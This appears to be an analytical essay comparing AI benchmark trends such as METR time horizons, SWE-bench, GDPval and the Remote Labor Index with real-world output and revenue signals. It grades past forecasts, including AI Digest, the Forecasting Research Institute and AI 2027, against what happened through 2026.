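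Even if a trend's slope is reliable, each doubling of the time horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in roughly 2023 and 2024, so a trend line that starts in 2023 may be too steep. But progress didn't slow down afterwards, which suggests that the distortion is not large.

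*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's November update, which adds much longer tasks. The benchmark can now measure longer time horizons, but few people will spend weeks on a task just to time it, and Faisal reports that most of the human times are now estimates. If those estimates were four times too high for the longest tasks, the newest horizons could be too high by as much as two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current pace.

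### Tasks chosen because a program can mark them

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic. METR accepts much of this criticism. It compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, and does not claim that a model with an 8-hour horizon can do a day's work for an experienced employee. It has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program tests it.

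The choice of tasks also affects the trend, because AI companies can train models on tasks that a program can grade. They do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. A benchmark can therefore show rapid progress that is real but limited to tasks like those it contains.

The November update tested this with a few tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models are improving, though. A year earlier, every model's evaluation designs were "clearly below the bar", whereas Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal.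 METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for them yet.

Coding benchmarks show a similar gap. In the METR check mentioned at the start, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and rejected about a third of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI fixes that passed. A fix can pass its tests and still break other code or ignore the project's conventions.

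Some of the best evidence comes from inside AI companies, where staff give agents work that they need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's agents did on such work. They finished 46% of delegated tasks that take researchers two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model).

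Naam finds a much larger gap at an 80% success rate. Faisal reports that Naam put the 80% horizons on internal work at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam extrapolates from METR's data and ECI scores to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, which is 177 times Google's figure. But the best model that month was not Google's, and comparing like with like lowers the ratio to the 41 mentioned in the previous section.

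Even that ratio may be due in large part to tasks that nobody could do, an objection that Naam discusses. Researchers sometimes ask an agent for something impossible or describe a task badly. If 15% of requests were like that, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With the curve used above for Opus 4.6, this would cut the 80% horizon from 71 minutes to 7 minutes, but the 50% horizon only from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. The gap at 50% is therefore more reliable, and it is still large.

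Scores can also miss improvements. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models use a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6%, modestly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.7%. But according to OpenAI, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. For many users, the time saved would matter more than the seven points.

### Tests built from paid work

One way to make benchmark tasks less artificial is to take them from people's jobs. For OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. In the original 2025 results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in nearly 48% of blind comparisons with human experts. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

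The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, uses larger jobs. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animated videos and games. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost the client about $630. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent at publication succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Agents often delivered corrupted files or unfinished work.

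In the autumn of 2025, AI came close to matching experts on GDPval but failed almost completely on the Remote Labor Index. Both results were valid, because the two tests of paid work set different tasks and have different standards for passing. GDPval tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well, while many of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects needed specialised design software and lasted several days. A model can win a GDPval comparison with a report that reads better but contains a mistake the reviewer missed, whereas a client who can't open a file will reject it at once. The Remote Labor Index figure is over a year old and is a poor guide to what current agents would score.

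Like GDPval, the Remote Labor Index doesn't test whether a model can find out what a client wants, because it excludes projects that depend on talking to the client. Human judges also make such tests slow and expensive to repeat. Vibe Code Bench, one of the sources Malo and colleagues use, gives a model up to five hours to build a web application from a short description, then uses software instead of human judges to test its functions. That is cheaper, but the score again covers only the functions that the tests try.

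Epoch AI has tried the most direct approach, giving models its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on such tasks. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its staff, including the two with the highest ECI scores. One small research institute's work is not typical of the economy, and a model that falls short of an employee can still be very useful to one. But employers who want to know whether a model can take over a job could run the same kind of test on their own work, and the results may differ a lot from what they would expect from its ECI score.

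## How the two kinds of signal have fared as forecasts

Since late 2024, several groups have asked people to predict both benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue, then published the predictions with the outcomes. These surveys show how predictable each signal is, but a predictable signal isn't necessarily useful. Someone could predict next year's top SWE-bench Verified score exactly and still be badly wrong about how much software people will finish with the model that achieves it. A fuller comparison also has to consider what each signal would have led people to believe at the time.

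### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Around December 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that most respondents came from X and the site's newsletter. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they were far more bullish than the public.

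| Question | Late 2024 | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
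| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave a starting figure from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew 4.8-fold. Even from the correct starting point, tripling would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

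Test scores have a ceiling, unlike revenue, so it is fairer to compare how early each forecast was passed. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, it passed the forecast of $16 billion around the start of August 2025, five months early. A steady rise on Cybench, the most underestimated benchmark, would have passed the forecast of 62% at almost the same time, so the two underestimates were about equally large.

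Some respondents had guessed that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew companies trained hard for the test and expected scores to climb quickly to about 90% and stop there.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, graded her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. Respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

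### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). The table compares some of their forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% by about the end of 2025 |
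| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert did not expect a score of 33% until the end of 2030, which was about five years too late. The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment, the set in use had only 15 hard problems and the leading models had each solved one, so OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% by solving five.

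The time-horizon forecast was out of date almost immediately. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the survey opened on 20 April, when the best model's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

The last two rows come from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd, a panel member, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most predictions. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Part of that rise may come from changes to the test, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. If many of those errors were wrong reference answers, no model could have come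 near 94% on the old version.

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the new pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, when he should have expected a rise from 2% to 4% to be followed by further doublings, such as from 10% to 20%.

The panel was right about slower signals. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

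Hard results surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, because he expected a wide gap between FrontierMath's problems, which already have known answers, and new mathematics. Rising FrontierMath scores were a better warning than he had thought.

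### How reality compares with AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes how AI could progress to superintelligence by the end of 2027, and gives dated figures for benchmarks, revenue, computing power and the speed-up of AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means that it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast, and put the overall pace at about 0.65.

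The scenario's forecasts had errors on both benchmarks and real-world signals. It predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion against a prediction of $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The speed-up of AI research was well behind the forecast. Time horizons grew at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, because the group had published a graph with a mistake in it. The higher figure compares actual progress with the curve the group's model should have produced, and the lower one with the curve it published.

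The overall grade also depends on the method of averaging. Averaging by category gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while the median of the individual predictions is 0.84. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They had by then dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from grading a different set of predictions.

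By September 2026, revenue was far ahead of the scenario. Todd notes that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company.

The grade for the speed-up of AI research rose from the worst to one of the best in three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI now makes progress at the company 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the scenario. The most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this below 4%. The new figure depends on METR's very uncertain guess about how much of the acceleration AI causes, so the grade could fall again.

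### What each signal implied at four dates

Surveys can only be used to grade written predictions, and hardly anyone wrote down predictions based on output counts. An alternative is to reconstruct what a careful reader would have concluded from each signal at a given date. The benchmark forecasts in the table start from the best model's 50% time horizon at that date and apply the doubling time in use at the time.

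| Date | What benchmark trends implied | What output counts implied | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A horizon of about 1 hour, doubling every 7 months, reaches 3.3 hours by February 2026 | Little effect: no visible change in new Python packages, and new iPhone apps up 6% in 2024 | The horizon reached about 12 hours by February 2026, but METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down |
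| September 2025 | A horizon of 2.3 hours reaches 4 hours by February 2026 at the old pace | Little effect: Judge's charts "flat at best" | About 12 hours in February, and 84% more new iPhone apps in early 2026 than a year before |
| March 2026 | A horizon of 12 hours reaches 48 to 57 hours by November | Mixed: Python packages flat in a study of 12 March, iPhone apps up sharply | About a working week by November, and nearly twice as many new Python packages in March as a year before |
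| Late 2026 | A horizon of a working week reaches a working month by about July 2027 | Large growth in apps, games and papers, little change in downloads or national productivity | Not yet known |

The doubling times behind the March 2026 row come from Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In April they shortened their estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. The forecast then came out a little high, though METR had changed its tasks by November, so the two horizons are not strictly comparable.

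Benchmark forecasts made at the first two dates were too low by a factor of about three if the central estimate of 12 hours is right, and too low even if the true figure was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. But they got the direction right, and anyone who acted on them would have prepared for much better coding agents. Output counts in September 2025 gave no reason to expect what happened in the following six months.

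The counts did accurately describe conditions at the time. Output had changed little by early 2025, and the developers in METR's trial were getting no faster. It was wrong to conclude from o3's score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified that AI could already do most of a programmer's bug-fixing, and the flat counts were a reason to doubt it.

Choosing a forecast was harder at the time than this comparison suggests. In September 2025 a forecaster could have used the faster pace of the previous year. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, which would have implied 7.5 hours by February 2026. The output counts available then were also incomplete. Demirer and colleagues later found that merged pull requests on GitHub had begun to rise above their trend in early 2025, when people were still describing software output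 as flat.

### The lag between benchmarks and software counts

The largest increases in software counts came between December 2025 and March 2026. The estimated lag depends on which gain in capability is assumed to have caused them. The table lists three candidates and the time from each to two of the increases.

| Gain in capability | Months until new iPhone apps were up 60% on the year (December 2025) | Months until new Python packages had nearly doubled on the year (March 2026) |
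|---|---|---|
| o3 scores 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified (December 2024) | 12 | 15 |
| GPT-5 reaches a horizon of 2.3 hours (August 2025) | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 1 | 4 |

Opus 4.5 is the most likely cause of the three, because Demirer and colleagues found that early Claude Code users began committing much more code after that model's release. But one month is very little time to learn a new model, build an app and get it through Apple's review, so people had probably started some of December's apps with older models. A lag of about four months is a reasonable central guess, and anything from one to fifteen months is defensible.

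Even that range assumes that benchmarks moved first, which is less obvious when comparing the two sharpest jumps. Redwood Research dates a big jump in time horizons to the very start of 2026, when app releases were already growing fast, though it also calls the measurement behind that jump unreliable.

An estimate from one episode is also a poor guide to the next. If about a third of lags differ from the typical lag by more than a factor of three, and the only observed lag is four months, the next has about a two-in-three chance of falling between one and nineteen months. That calculation ignores any uncertainty in the four-month figure.

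Many programmers now have an agent installed and can try a better model on the day it comes out, which should shorten the lag, but slow store reviews would lengthen it. The estimate applies only to software, and gains in national productivity would take much longer to appear.

### Have footprints ever led?

The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they gave a usable warning, while output counts looked unremarkable until the change had arrived. The trend in time horizons was public in March 2025, nine months before the growth in new apps became dramatic. Gallagher and Dimmendaal's study shows the risk of waiting for output data, since it reported no surge in new Python packages in the same month that the surge came.

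The best argument for using real-world output as an indicator is that in 2024 and early 2025 benchmark scores rose enormously while ordinary work barely changed. A company that cut its programming staff because of those scores would have regretted it. Benchmarks alone did not show which gains would matter to users. When counts of real-world output later rose, they showed that people could use the new models for something outside a test.

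Real-world signals that moved before the benchmarks did are harder to find. Revenue from coding agents comes closest, but it was ahead only of other real-world signals, because time horizons had been rising for years by September 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo quote Anthropic's statement from that month that Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year and that its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. By the following April, according to Kokotajlo and colleagues, its revenue was over $2.5 billion a year. In September 2025, that revenue would have been a better guide to what was coming than app stores or package registries.

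In one clear case, evidence from real work corrected an estimate that was too high. *AI 2027* assumed a larger speed-up from AI in early 2025 than the AI Futures Project now believes there was. The project explained in a reply to a reader that it made the estimate before METR's first trial came out. It now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had once assumed for the beginning of that year, so the trial moved its estimate by most of a year.

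The correction came from a controlled trial of 16 people rather than an output count. Flat output counts were consistent with the correction, but also with a large speed-up among the few people who had adopted the tools.

### Forecasts made from real-world signals

Very few people have made dated forecasts from footprints. Judge described only what output had done so far, as did Gallagher and Dimmendaal. The blogger fragwyz made a forecast, but underestimated how soon half of new Steam games would disclose AI use.

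Forecasts of revenue from past revenue have a mixed record. Epoch AI estimated when Anthropic's revenue would overtake OpenAI's by fitting a steady growth rate to each, and considered 2026 or 2027 consistent with the result. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by August 2026. The companies' own projections were too low. The Information reported that the two had projected combined revenue of $85 billion by 2027, which it called optimistic. Their annualised revenue reached $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Even an accurate revenue forecast doesn't show what the models can do.

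Other forecasts concern real-world effects of AI that are years away. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each be worth $10 billion. The median expert put the chance at 5% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032.

The AI Futures Project's August update is a rare forecast of AI capability from real-world signals. It predicts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to base this prediction on time horizons alone, but added two other methods because nobody knows what horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

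Its preferred method extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Uplift minus 1 is what grows steadily, because an uplift of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or until about May 2028.

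The date depends heavily on the present uplift, which people have found hard to measure. With the same method, an uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, gives about May 2030. An uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, gives September 2027.

The other new method assumes that revenue rises with capability, and the group finds that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecaster then has to guess the leading company's revenue when the Automated Coder arrives. Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it also depends on prices and the supply of chips.

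Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three. The group admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, though its members tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

Three months later, they brought their forecasts forward because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, and they now expect an AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. METR's main evidence was that Anthropic's scores on a benchmark index were rising faster, so benchmark results changed forecasts that had relied partly on uplift and revenue.

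Benchmark forecasts have a longer record, but it is still short, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. AI Digest's survey for 2026 should help a little. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it asks about uplift, benchmarks, revenue and public opinion, so in early 2027 researchers will be able to compare the same people's forecasting errors on all four.
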